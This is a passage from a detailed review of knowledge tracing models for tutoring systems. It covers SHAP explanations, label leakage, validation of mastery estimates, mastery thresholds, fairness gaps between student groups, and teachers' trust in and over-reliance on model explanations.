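With all 13 features, the trees had an AUC of 0.777 on the 2012 data and 0.786 on the 2009 data, compared with 0.700 and 0.720 for DKT. That advantage comes from the extra information, since the trees only matched DKT on both datasets without it, with an AUC of 0.697 on the 2012 data. Padi and colleagues therefore withdrew an earlier claim that the trees were better by 7.7 to 9.7 percentage points.

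Giving DKT the extra features raised its scores only to 0.708 and 0.723, perhaps because of the simple way they were added and the lack of tuning. Logistic regression, whose coefficients a school can read directly, reached 0.756 and 0.754 with the same features. Some schools might accept the remaining gap of 0.02 or 0.03 so that they don't need a separate explainer.

The feature rankings were very stable, with average rank correlations of 0.989 to 1.000 across different splits of the students and across the two ways TreeSHAP can fill in missing features. With 13 features, swapping two adjacent ones gives a correlation of 0.9945, so 0.989 corresponds to two such swaps. In the 2012 data, changing the fill-in method swapped recent accuracy with time spent on the current question, and swapped the two least important features, but left the rest of the ranking unchanged.

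Part of this agreement comes from the study's design. Any two different splits share, on average, 70% of their training students. Padi and colleagues report 15 runs, five for each of three seeds, but they shuffled the students using the sum of the seed and the run number, which produced only seven different shuffles. The trees also used every training row and every feature, so a new seed changed little apart from the split. DKT starts from random weights, so its explanations could vary more, but this study doesn't measure by how much.

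A dashboard would more likely display a short list than all 13 ranks, and short lists were less steady when the time spent on the current question was left out, as it must be in a working tutor. Without it, the top five features on the 2009 data overlapped by 0.844 on average between splits, where overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists that share four of their five features overlap by 0.667, so the average would be about 0.844 if nearly half the comparisons had one feature different and the rest had none.

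For the faithfulness test, Padi and colleagues ranked the features on one group of students, removed the highest-ranked ones, trained new trees and tested them on another group. They compared SHAP with random removal and with two simpler rankings, split gain and permutation importance. Split gain adds up how much a feature improves the fit each time a tree uses it. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much worse the predictions become. The table gives the AUC of the retrained trees on the 2012 data. A lower AUC means that the removed features were more important.

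| Features removed | Top by SHAP | Random, average of ten draws | Top by split gain | Top by permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.757 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.750 | 0.647 | 0.668 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.632 | 0.586 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.688 | 0.596 | 0.568 |

Removing the five features with the highest SHAP scores lowered the AUC from 0.777 to 0.647, while random removal lowered it to 0.750. On the 2009 data, the AUC was 0.693 after the same step and 0.762 after random removal. Removal by SHAP score lowered the AUC more than random removal at every stage on both data sets. After a single removal, the difference is only about twice the usual variation between random draws, so the larger removals provide most of the evidence.

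The simpler rankings did about as well as SHAP. Removing the seven features picked by permutation importance hurt the model more than removing SHAP's seven, and split gain often picked the same features as SHAP. Split gain did worse than random at the first step on the 2009 data, where removing its features left an AUC of 0.784, against 0.780 for random removal. Padi and colleagues conclude that any reasonable ranking, not just SHAP's, is faithful in this sense.

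The 2012 figures also suggest some redundancy among the features. Removing the top three lowered performance by 0.062, and removing the next two lowered it by a further 0.068, although SHAP ranks them lower. The top three include the student's accuracy on the skill and her overall accuracy. Her accuracy over the last ten answers ranks fourth, and it can probably substitute for both until it is removed too.

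### How leaked answers changed the explanation

An earlier version of the study reached a different conclusion about the 2009 data. Accuracy over the last ten answers ranked first of the 13 features, with an average SHAP score of 1.384. Padi and colleagues had classed that feature under "recency and spacing", so the timing of practice seemed to matter most. On that basis, they recommended spaced review for teaching.

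The cause was the duplicate rows that Wilson and colleagues had described ten years before. *Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (2018) had already removed them for fair comparison. In the release that Padi and colleagues used, 459,208 rows have a skill tag, but only 283,105 are separate answers. On the repeated rows, the student's "last ten answers" already include the answer the model is supposed to predict.

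Padi and colleagues rebuilt the data with one row per answer. Recent accuracy then fell to fifth place, with a score of 0.213, and question difficulty came first, as it did in the 2012 data. They withdrew the claim that the two data sets differ sharply, along with the advice about spaced review. They also moved recent accuracy to the group of features about past success, because it measures how often a student was right lately, not how she spread out her practice. The 2009 data have no clock times, so they can't support conclusions about spacing.

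The SHAP ranking of the old model may have been faithful, since the model did rely on recent accuracy. But it did so because recent accuracy revealed the answer in that file. A teacher who learned that recent accuracy dominated the prediction would have mistaken a result of how the spreadsheet was saved for a fact about how students learn. In a live tutor, where the answer doesn't exist yet, the same feature would be much less useful than the test suggested.

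Faithfulness tests can't reliably catch a leaked feature, because the model usually does use it, but they can still turn up warning signs. On the old data, the retrained trees scored 0.805 with one feature removed and 0.817 with two, so predictions improved as information was taken away. This stopped happening once the duplicates were removed. A simpler check exposed the duplicates by measuring how well each feature predicts the answer by itself. A summary of past behaviour that separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly is a sign of leakage.

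The remove-and-retrain test did expose a different leak in the same project. Padi and colleagues at first measured a skill's difficulty separately for each answer, as the share of the other answers on that skill that were right. If seven of ten answers were right, this share would be 6/9 (0.67) for each right answer and 7/9 (0.78) for each wrong one, so the trees could memorise which value meant right and which meant wrong.

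The trick is useless for new students, and the AUC dropped from about 0.77 to 0.63. The skill's difficulty accounted for about 36% of the total SHAP importance. The explanation was again an accurate description of a faulty model. The ranking failed the retraining test, presumably because the trees predicted better without the top-ranked feature, and this failure led Padi and colleagues to the bug.

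Deep networks can also learn to use leaked answers. In *Addressing Label Leakage in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2024), DKT and AKT did significantly worse on a copy of the 2009 data with duplicated concept tags, while versions designed to block the leak did not. The standard networks had probably learned to copy the answer from the row above, which doesn't help when the test hides that answer. The drop was larger in data with many concepts per question. A faithful attribution for such a network would rank the previous row highest, and a teacher might easily mistake this for evidence that recent practice matters most.

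*Enhancing Knowledge Tracing through Leakage-Free and Recency-Aware Embeddings* describes a test in which the model predicts all the rows of one question together, before it receives the answer to any of them, and the tester averages the results. This keeps leaked answers from inflating the score, but it doesn't fix a network that has already learned to copy them.

### From a global ranking to one student

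Padi and colleagues tested a global explanation, which is an average over thousands of answers. A teacher looks at a local explanation, which gives the reasons for one student's prediction. Those reasons can change while the average stays the same. The invented figures below show the size of two features' scores for two students, before and after a vendor retrains the model.

| | Recent accuracy, before | Difficulty, before | Recent accuracy, after | Difficulty, after |
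|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The global ranking is stable, with recent accuracy ahead of difficulty by the same margin both times. But the main reason for Ana's prediction has changed from her recent accuracy to the difficulty of the question, and the main reason for Ben's has changed from difficulty to recent accuracy. Padi and colleagues say they didn't test local explanations, and they call testing them the most consequential work still to do.

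In one of three examples that Padi and colleagues give, a student got all 21 of her test questions wrong, and the model gave her a 0.108 chance of success. Her accuracy over the last ten answers has a SHAP score of −1.254, and her accuracy on the skill has a score of −1.221. The scores are in log-odds, so together they divide her predicted odds of a right answer by about 12. Question difficulty, which ranks first globally, isn't among the main reasons for her prediction. The explanation sounds sensible, but the two accuracy measures are correlated, and a retrained model might shift much of the score from one to the other. Padi and colleagues offer these explanations as hypotheses about the model, not as advice to teachers.

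This gap weakens the case for SHAP in particular. Split gain and permutation importance passed the test about as well, although they can only rank features for the model as a whole. SHAP can also break down a single prediction, but that breakdown has not been tested.

Remove-and-retrain can't simply be applied to one student, because retraining changes the model for everybody. Deletion is closer to what a teacher needs. Li and colleagues removed each student's own top-ranked answers, so their results are evidence about local explanations of deep networks, but only on average. AUC could fall sharply even if the explanations were good for most students and worthless for the rest. Hiding random answers throughout training might help, because records with gaps would then be normal inputs. But the tutor would have to run on that same network, or the test would again apply to a different model.

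Local stability is easier to check. A vendor could set one student's record aside, train the model 20 times on different samples of other students, and explain her prediction each time. If recent accuracy is the main reason in 19 of the 20 explanations, her teacher can reasonably discuss it with her. If it is the main reason in 11 and difficulty is the main reason in 9, the dashboard should show both reasons or neither.

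## Testing whether a mastery estimate reflects what the student knows

If 20 retrained models all estimate Ana's mastery of fractions at 0.35 because of her recent errors, her teacher knows the reason for the estimate but does not yet know whether Ana can add fractions. A written test would help the teacher find out.

### Accurate predictions for the wrong reasons

Developers usually judge a model by how well it predicts answers, but a model can predict well without any information about the students. Suppose 100 students each answer an easy question, which 90 get right, and a hard one, which 30 get right. A model that predicts 0.90 for every student on the easy question and 0.30 on the hard one has an AUC of 0.81 and is perfectly calibrated. But its predictions are the same for all 100 students, so a teacher can't use them to find out which students need help.

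Real models do use the student's history, but they may not be inferring mastery of a concept from it. Ding and Larson's results suggest that DKT mostly picks up overall ability. Models may also pick up engagement. *Predicting Students' Future Success* points out that a model able to infer engagement will predict answers better than one that can't, even if both model ability equally well. In an example from Huang and colleagues (2015), two knowledge tracing models were fitted to the same data, and the one that predicted better implied that students' knowledge fell as they practised correctly.

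Yamkovenko, Hogg and colleagues at Khan Academy (2025) looked for such problems at scale in *Practical Evaluation of Deep Knowledge Tracing Models for use in Learning Platforms*. They trained DKT and SAKT on 114 million answers by about 564,000 students of sixth-grade mathematics, and both networks had an AUC of 0.81. The researchers then invented two students who gave the same 14 answers in a different order. One got seven questions on ratios right and then seven on negative signs wrong, and the other answered the negative-sign questions first. SAKT's predictions for ratios fell while the first student was missing the questions on negative signs, even though that student had answered every ratio question correctly. By the end, the two students' predictions differed by more than 0.10. Over all pairings of 38 exercises, the average difference due to order was 0.28.

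This behaviour may well help the networks predict. A student who has just missed seven questions may be tired or clicking at random, so she is more likely to miss the next one too, whatever the topic. But her knowledge of ratios hasn't changed, so a dashboard that shows the prediction as her mastery of ratios would be wrong.

With a cutoff of 0.5, the networks also predicted a right answer for about half of the questions that students went on to miss. Yamkovenko and colleagues warn that learning gaps would go undetected and advise against using the models where the stakes are high. The networks had most trouble with isolated wrong answers. These could be slips by students who knew the material, but answer logs can't distinguish slips from gaps in knowledge.

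### Comparing estimates with a post-test

In *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing*, Scruggs, Baker and McLaren compared mastery estimates with students' scores on a test outside the tutoring system. Their data came from 598 sixth-graders at five schools in the northeastern United States, who studied decimals in an online tutor for six days and then took a 43-question test. The researchers knew of no earlier paper that had made this comparison for DKT or its successors.

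They trained DKT and DKVMN on the tutor's records, along with BKT and Performance Factors Analysis (PFA), a logistic regression on counts of a student's past successes and failures on each skill. For each network, they estimated a student's mastery of a skill by averaging the network's predictions over all the items on that skill that the student had attempted. For BKT and PFA, they tried both this average and the usual final estimate. The table shows how strongly each estimate correlated with the test score on the same skill.

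| Estimate | Ordering decimals | Number line | Completing a sequence | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT, averaged | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| DKVMN, averaged | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| PFA, averaged | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| BKT, averaged | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| BKT, final | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| PFA, final | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The networks beat BKT's final estimate on most skills, even though BKT's developers designed it to estimate knowledge. But much of that advantage comes from averaging. With averaged estimates for both, DKT's lead over BKT on ordering decimals shrinks from 0.27 to 0.06, and PFA, which has only a few parameters, does about as well as DKT.

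Averaging helped partly because nearly all the final estimates for three of the skills had moved close to 0 or 1, while few students got everything right or everything wrong on the test. That can't be the whole explanation, because averaging also helped for ordering decimals, where the final estimates stayed between 0.05 and 0.95.

An average is an odd mastery estimate, though, because it doesn't show whether the student improved. If a student's predictions rise from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, and it would be the same if they had fallen from 0.8 to 0.2. The average may summarise six days of work well, but a tutor deciding whether the student can stop practising today needs to know her current mastery. The study didn't test DKT's latest predictions, which are what a tutor would have at that moment.

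A second study, *How Well do Contemporary Knowledge Tracing Algorithms Predict the Knowledge Carried out...* (Baker, Scruggs and colleagues, 2023), compared ten algorithms on data from Decimal Point, a game in which students teach decimals to visiting aliens. The 500 middle school students who played it took a 37-question test afterwards. This study included a simple baseline, the share of questions on a skill that the student got right at the first attempt.

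The table shows results averaged over the game's five skills. The typical error is the root mean square difference between the estimate and the test score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Logistic Knowledge Tracing is a regression that accounts for each question's difficulty and gives more weight to recent answers. Elo adapts the chess rating system by treating each answer as a match between student and question. This version also rates the student's overall proficiency.

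| Estimate | Average correlation with test | Average typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic Knowledge Tracing, averaged | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Elo with overall proficiency, averaged | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| DKVMN, averaged | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| PFA, final | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| BKT, averaged | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Share right at first attempt | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| DKT, averaged | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| BKT, final | 0.37 | 0.36 |

DKT did no better than counting right answers. DKVMN did better, but so did two much simpler models. Baker and colleagues suspect that DKT needed more data. They give no significance tests because the data violated too many of the usual assumptions, so small differences in the table mean little.

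PFA shows why correlation isn't enough. It ranked students fairly well but had by far the largest errors, because nearly all its final estimates were above 0.99 or below 0.01. A teacher could use it to choose which five students to help first, but it would not work for a tutoring system that applies a mastery threshold. Even the best models were typically off by about a third of the scale. Some of that error comes from the test, which had only two questions on number lines, so a student could only score 0, 0.5 or 1 on that skill.

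Neither study checked whether an estimate is specific to its skill. If DKT's estimate for addition predicts the sorting score just as well as it predicts the addition score, it is probably measuring general ability rather than skill at addition. The researchers had the data to test this with one more table of correlations.

*Module 4*, a set of course slides on deep models, says that the skill estimates built into some networks are rarely if ever compared with post-tests. It also mentions unpublished work in which DKVMN's built-in estimates did worse than its averaged predictions. EKT produces its estimates by the same method, so it may have the same weakness, though an unpublished result is limited evidence. *Beyond Scores* (2026) reports that mastery estimates from NeuralCDM were higher for concepts on which students gave more right answers. This is only partly reassuring, because such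 a network is also trained on right and wrong answers.

In *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025) used the next lesson in place of a test. The 543 students used Rori, a mathematics tutor that works over WhatsApp in several African countries. The researchers grouped students by BKT's estimate at the end of one short lesson, then measured each group's accuracy in the next lesson on the same topic.

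| BKT estimate at the end of a lesson | Accuracy in the next lesson |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 53% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 63% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 65% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 64% |
| 0.9 to 0.95 | 66% |
| 0.95 to 0.98 | 69% |
| 0.98 and above | 83% |

Estimates of 0.6 and 0.94 led to almost the same result, and the jump came at 0.98, so it makes little difference here whether a school sets the cutoff at 0.8 or 0.9. But students who do well in one lesson tend to do well in the next, regardless of what they learned. When the researchers allowed for differences between students and between lessons, the gap between the top and bottom groups fell from 30 percentage points to about 7, so most of the raw gap seems to come from who the students are and which lessons they took.

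### One cutoff, six models

In *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026) examined what happens to a mastery threshold when a platform replaces its model. They applied 12 cutoffs from 0.50 to 0.99 to BKT, PFA and the four networks DKT, SAKT, AKT and SAINT (another attention model). The data came from ASSISTments mathematics, EdNet test preparation, a database course at an Australian university and Junyi Academy mathematics, with up to 200,000 answers from each.

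The study analyzes sequences, each consisting of one student's answers on one skill. A sequence counts as advancing once the model's output reaches the cutoff. That output is the mastery estimate for BKT and the predicted chance of a right answer for the other models. The table shows the share of sequences that advanced at a cutoff of 0.80.

| Model | AUC on ASSISTments | ASSISTments | EdNet | Database course | Junyi |
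|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT | 0.567 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 66.7% | 98.6% |
| PFA | 0.709 | 33.2% | 4.5% | 56.0% | 57.0% |
| DKT | 0.750 | 11.3% | under 1% | 100% | 4.7% |
| SAKT | 0.734 | 11.4% | 2.8% | 100% | 4.9% |
| AKT | 0.730 | 12.7% | under 1% | 100% | 4.8% |
| SAINT | 0.713 | 6.9% | 0.3% | 100% | 6.1% |

If a platform with data like ASSISTments' replaced BKT with DKT and kept the cutoff at 0.80, its predictions would improve a lot, but the share of sequences that advance would drop from 88.9% to 11.3%. Most students would be stuck even though what they know hadn't changed.

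In the database course, by contrast, every sequence advanced under every network. Meng and colleagues point to the course's small number of skills (13) and high share of right answers (71.8%). The high share of right answers can't be enough to explain the result, because students on Junyi got 69.8% right and only about 5% of sequences there advanced under the networks. Junyi has 1,278 skills and much shorter records for each skill.

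These results don't show that BKT made better decisions. On ASSISTments, it advanced sequences after an average of only 1.4 answers. Raising its cutoff from 0.50 to 0.80 changed students' accuracy on their next five answers by at most 0.005 on any of the four data sets, so its estimate barely separated students who were ready from those who weren't. Its AUC was also close to chance, and well below the 0.73 that Khajah and colleagues got from plain BKT on other ASSISTments data, so a better-fitted BKT might have behaved differently. DKT selected students more usefully, since the same change of cutoff raised later accuracy by 0.131, but it left very few students to benefit.

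### Why 0.95 is not always 0.95

The usual cutoff of 0.95 comes from BKT, where it applies to the mastery estimate. A network instead outputs P(right), the predicted chance of a right answer, which may never reach 0.95. The slip rate in the earlier BKT example is 0.10, so even a student who has certainly mastered the skill answers correctly only 90% of the time, and an accurate network will never predict 0.95 for her. The table uses BKT's formula to convert between mastery and P(right) for three made-up skills.

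| Slip rate | Guess rate | Highest possible P(right) | P(right) when mastery is 0.95 | Mastery when P(right) is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.72 | Never reached |

So a developer can't fix the problem by choosing one lower cutoff for the network. A cutoff of 0.80 is lenient for the skill in the top row and impossible to reach for the one in the bottom row, where even students who know the material get a quarter of the questions wrong.

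Meng and colleagues say the difference in outputs is part of the reason the models' results differed so much, and it does seem to be only part. With a slip rate of 0.10 and a guess rate of 0.20, a mastery of 0.80 corresponds to a P(right) of 0.76, and that small a shift probably wouldn't take coverage from 11% to 89%. The study also smoothed the networks' outputs, adding 30% of each new prediction to 70% of the previous smoothed value. If the smoothed value is 0.60 and the network's prediction jumps to 0.90 and stays there, the smoothed value goes to 0.69, 0.75, 0.797 and 0.83, so the student needs four more answers to pass 0.80. BKT's and PFA's outputs had no such delay. Like the networks, PFA predicts right answers, and its 33% coverage on ASSISTments lies between the other two figures. This suggests that the type of output explains a good deal of the gap and that smoothing and other differences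 explain the rest. The researchers also tried unsmoothed outputs but report no coverage figures for them.

Calibration checks predictions against students' answers, not against their mastery of the skill. A calibrated 0.90 means that nine in ten answers are right, but the same probability of a right answer can correspond to different levels of mastery. In the table's middle row, a perfectly calibrated 0.75 corresponds to a mastery of 0.79, while in the bottom row it means that the student has certainly mastered the skill. Calibrating a mastery estimate properly would require knowing which students have mastered the skill, which nobody can observe. BKT instead assumes fixed slip and guess rates, so its 0.95 is an estimate of mastery, but its accuracy depends on those assumptions.

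Meng and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a cutoff by its consequences. They score each one as

U = later accuracy − a × (practice needed) − c × (share who don't advance)

The weights a and c express how much a school minds extra practice and how much it minds holding students back. Suppose, leaving practice aside, that a stricter cutoff raises later accuracy by 0.13 but lowers the share of students who advance from 70% to 11%. The penalty for holding students back is 0.03 at c = 0.05, so the stricter cutoff scores higher, but 0.30 at c = 0.50, so it scores much lower. Over 30 combinations of weights, the average best cutoff ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 for the networks and from 0.50 to 0.89 for BKT, and in half of the combinations the two differed by more than 0.10. The formula doesn't determine the weights, so someone has to choose and state them.

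With one fixed pair of weights, the researchers also applied the best cutoff for one model to another. Moving a cutoff between networks worsened the result by 0.010 on average. Moving one between BKT and PFA worsened it by 0.058, nearly as much as moving one from either of them to a network. BKT and PFA are both old, simple models, so a model's age or complexity is a poor guide to whether another model's cutoff will work for it.

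### Who gets to advance

The study divided students into four groups by their earlier accuracy. In the most unequal setting, sequences from the strongest group advanced 3.26 times as often as those from the weakest. The gap alone doesn't show unfairness, because students with weaker records may know less, and a valid model would then advance fewer of them. Judging whether the gap is fair would require an independent test of the students who didn't advance. The grouping is also a little unclear, because it uses accuracy in the training data, but each student belongs to only one part of the data, so students in the test set have no training answers.

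A stricter cutoff did not reliably ensure that everyone who advanced was equally ready. In some settings the gap in later accuracy between the strongest and weakest groups barely changed, and in others it narrowed partly because fewer weak students advanced and were counted. If 60 of 100 weaker students advance and get 60% right afterwards, and a stricter rule advances only ten, who get 80% right, the average rises even though no student has learned more and 50 who would have advanced are still practising. At cutoffs of 0.90 or higher, 57% of the configurations had fewer than 30 advancing cases, too few for a stable figure.

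Meng and colleagues tried adding rules, such as requiring that at least 25% of the weakest group advance and that the strongest group advance no more than twice as often as the weakest. At least one cutoff satisfied the rules in 81% of the settings, with a median loss of 0.072 in U. Such rules limit how unequal advancement can be, but they don't make the estimates more accurate.

These results all come from past records. No student in the data advanced or stayed behind because of these cutoffs, so the study can't show what would happen to a student who practised longer. Later accuracy is also known only for sequences that crossed the cutoff, so the study can't show whether a student whose estimate stayed at 0.79 was in fact ready.

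A randomized experiment can test whether a mastery estimate reflects what the student knows. *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* (Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues, 2025) compared two randomly assigned mastery rules in the learning system ALEKS. According to Meng and colleagues, the stricter rule modestly improved how much students retained, though the effect varied between students and subjects. The same design would work for comparing BKT with a neural network, and a platform could run the experiment while switching models.

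### Errors for different groups of students

A model can also be accurate on average but wrong about some groups of students. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but not fair enough*, found in simulations that knowledge tracing is much more equitable than giving everyone the same amount of practice. But it can still be inequitable when the model is inaccurate, for example because its parameters are estimated from the whole population.

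In the earlier BKT example, with a prior of 0.40 and a learning rate of 0.15, two right answers bring the estimate to 0.95. For a group of students in which only 10% know the skill beforehand and the learning rate is 0.05, the same two answers should give 0.74. A tutor still using the original parameters would estimate 0.95 and advance these students, though about a quarter of them wouldn't have learned the skill.

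In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the most comprehensive audit of deep models so far. They tested DKT, DKVMN, SAKT and AKT on 15.9 million mathematics answers from Eedi and on a smaller set of assessment results from Britain's Open University. On Eedi, all four models predicted less accurately for students eligible for free school meals or similar support, a common British marker of poverty. The gap in AUC was 0.018 for DKT, DKVMN and SAKT, and 0.023 for AKT. The gaps between boys and girls were tiny.

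AKT was also the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.807 against 0.757 to 0.765 for the others. When the researchers removed its difficulty estimates for individual questions, the AUC fell to 0.766 and the gap between richer and poorer students returned to the level of the other models. They conclude that AKT's greater accuracy partly harms disadvantaged students. That conclusion is harsh, because the gap grew by 0.005 while overall AUC rose by about 0.04. Predictions for poorer students almost certainly improved too, but slightly less than those for richer students.

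The difference between the two groups is larger on some skills than it is on average. The audit measured this difference as the area between the groups' ROC curves. A ROC curve shows, at every cutoff, the share of right answers a model identifies and the share of wrong ones it mistakes for right, so an area of zero means that the model separates right from wrong answers equally well for both groups. For AKT, the area was 0.023 overall but 0.122 on the worst skill. Small samples inflate this measure, and chance alone would give a typical skill about 0.018. Even so, up to 39 of 195 skills showed a difference too large to put down to chance. In *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, Stinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) similarly found that, among 8,549 students, BKT was equally accurate on average for stronger and weaker readers, but not on specific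 skills.

On the Open University data, the result depended on the mark at which an answer counted as right. With a pass mark of 70, prediction was less accurate for women than for men. At 60 the difference was not significant, and at 40, the official pass mark, it was larger than at 70. Dang and colleagues also tried two standard remedies, reweighting the training data and penalising the network when its hidden state reveals a student's group. The gaps narrowed in only one case, in which AKT's AUC fell from 0.839 to 0.711.

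AUC measures how well a model ranks right and wrong answers within each group, so a gap in AUC doesn't show whether the model underestimates or overestimates poorer students. Those errors call for opposite responses, since an underestimated student wastes time and an overestimated one moves on too soon. A cutoff can also enlarge a real difference between groups. On Eedi, poorer students got 53% of questions right and the others got 60%, but at a cutoff of 0.5, the share of predicted right answers differed by about 11 percentage points instead of 7. This can happen even with a calibrated model. If it gives every student in one group a 0.55 chance of answering correctly and every student in another 0.45, a cutoff of 0.5 predicts that everyone in the first group will be right and everyone in the second will be wrong.

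The audit covers only a minority of Eedi students because income data were missing for 71% of them. It also compares predictions with later answers on the same platform. Testing whether mastery estimates are fair would require a post-test like the ones for decimals, with enough students in each group to compare the errors. Scruggs and colleagues needed 598 students to compare algorithms on four skills. Comparing income groups on Eedi's 296 skills would require far more, so a school would probably have to test only the few skills where a wrong decision does the most harm.

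## Whether explanations help teachers judge predictions

Even a model whose mastery estimates mostly agree with a written test will be wrong about some students, and often only their teacher can notice. *A Survey of Explainable Knowledge Tracing* lists greater trust among the benefits of explanations, but more trust is an improvement only if the predictions are accurate.

Suppose a dashboard gives Ana a 35% chance of solving a graphing exercise and cites two slope exercises that she missed. The explanation could have four effects, which studies often merge:

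- her teacher understands what the model based its prediction on;
- he trusts the system more;
- he notices when a prediction is wrong;
- Ana learns more because of what he does next.

*The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance* measured understanding, trust and acceptance of recommendations among 41 chemistry teachers, and found that all three tended to rise together. The teachers also understood explanations based on chemistry better than explanations based on data. The correlation doesn't show whether the recommendations were good, so greater acceptance isn't necessarily an improvement.

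How much people trust a source can also differ from how much they use it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study of only eight students, the students trusted AI systems little but relied on them heavily because they were easy to reach and anonymous. They trusted human experts more but avoided asking them for fear of being judged.

### Which explanation teachers prefer

Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting the Explainers*, interviewed 26 university teachers of scientific and technical subjects, five of them in a pilot, about explanations of neural networks' predictions. The networks predicted whether students would pass a course from 110 features of their online behaviour, such as how often they paused a video.

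Each of the 21 teachers in the main study considered two courses. For each course, they picked the features they expected to matter, then looked at three unlabelled charts and chose the explanation they agreed with most. LIME produced one chart and SHAP produced another. The researchers made the third deliberately wrong by switching some features from signs of passing to signs of failing.

| Course | LIME | SHAP | Deliberately wrong chart |
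|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, partly in class | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 9 | 0 | 2 |

The 21 teachers chose the wrong chart 12 times out of 42, and random guessing would have given about 14. Only three teachers chose the same method for both courses. Swamy and colleagues suggest that teachers trusted whichever chart confirmed what they already believed. The evidence for this is weak, since the features a teacher had picked beforehand agreed with the chosen chart in only about 26% of cases.

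Whatever the reason for teachers' preference, it is a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful to the network. Teachers know about students and courses, but they can't use a chart to check what the network did. The study also doesn't show that either LIME or SHAP was right, and the two disagreed about the same networks.

### Effects on trust, decisions and learning

*Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen, 2025) asked 12 university teaching staff to choose exercises for simulated students and decide when to stop. The subject was teaching camels to travel in space, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each teacher taught three students with BKT, three with PFA and three with DKT, without knowing which model was in use. The screen always showed the student's past results and the model's predictions, and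 with BKT and PFA it also showed a graph of the student's estimated ability.

The teachers rated BKT and PFA as more usable and trustworthy than DKT, but their students needed about the same number of exercises to reach mastery with each model. Teachers stopped too early in 16% of the simulations with BKT, 5% with PFA and 3% with DKT, or about six, two and one out of 36. These counts are too small to rank the models, but they don't suggest that the ability graph prevented mistakes.

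The models differed much more when a program made the decisions. With DKT, the program stopped too early in 24% of cases, and students needed a median of 14 exercises to reach mastery, compared with 6 with BKT and PFA. The teachers seem to have made up for DKT's weaknesses, perhaps by looking at the student's past answers.

Other studies tested explanations on students. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), Conati, Barral and colleagues used a tutoring system that teaches an algorithm and gives hints such as "use the reset button less". In one version, students could also open as many as six pages explaining why and how the system had chosen a hint. Of 72 students, 47 received hints, 30 of them with explanations available and 17 without.

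The 24 students who opened an explanation trusted the hints more, found them more helpful and were keener to use them again than the 17 who had no explanations. Those who opened one didn't learn measurably more. On average they achieved 49% of the improvement possible between the two tests, compared with 45% for the others (p = 0.7).

The gain in trust may be partly due to which students were excluded. The analysis left out six students who never opened an explanation, some of them because they hadn't wanted hints at all. Students with the same attitude remained in the comparison group and could have lowered its ratings.

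Conati and colleagues also found that explanations seemed to help less conscientious students learn and to hinder more conscientious ones. But they tested 11 personal characteristics, and 11 independent tests at the usual 5% level have about a 43% chance of producing at least one false positive.

In a follow-up, *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) recruited only students who scored low on conscientiousness and on enjoyment of demanding thinking. For 20 of them, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint. The other 16 had to click for it, and only seven did. The group that saw the explanation automatically achieved 70% of the possible improvement, compared with 20% for the other group.

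That difference is very large, but both groups had explanations available, so the comparison is about how to present them. The version that opened automatically also made the hint more prominent, and students may have learned more because they noticed the hint. The two students in the second group who spent by far the longest on the later pages learned very little.

*Beyond Scores* (2026) tested whether explanations helped 21 trainee teachers judge how well students had mastered each concept. One group had no tool, another had statistics such as question difficulty, and a third had both statistics and explanations of why the system reached one diagnosis rather than another and what would change it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error fell by 0.013 in the group with no tool, 0.033 with statistics alone and 0.063 with statistics and explanations.

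Only the 0.063 change was statistically significant. No group improved significantly more than another, which is the comparison that matters. The groups were small, and even the trainees without a tool had tried the full version during training, which may have reduced the differences between groups.

### Over-reliance

People over-rely on a system when they follow it even though it is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured over-reliance among 47 trained tutors and 48 other people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor's written praise for a student was effective. They judged 20 cases in each condition, and GPT-4's verdict was right in 16 of them. The table gives the results for the trained tutors.

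| What the tutors saw | Tutors' errors when GPT-4 was wrong | Tutors' errors when GPT-4 was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 25% | 70% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 21% | 70% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 65% | 20% | 71% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75% | 16% | 73% |
| Verdict, highlighting and reasons | 72% | 16% | 73% |

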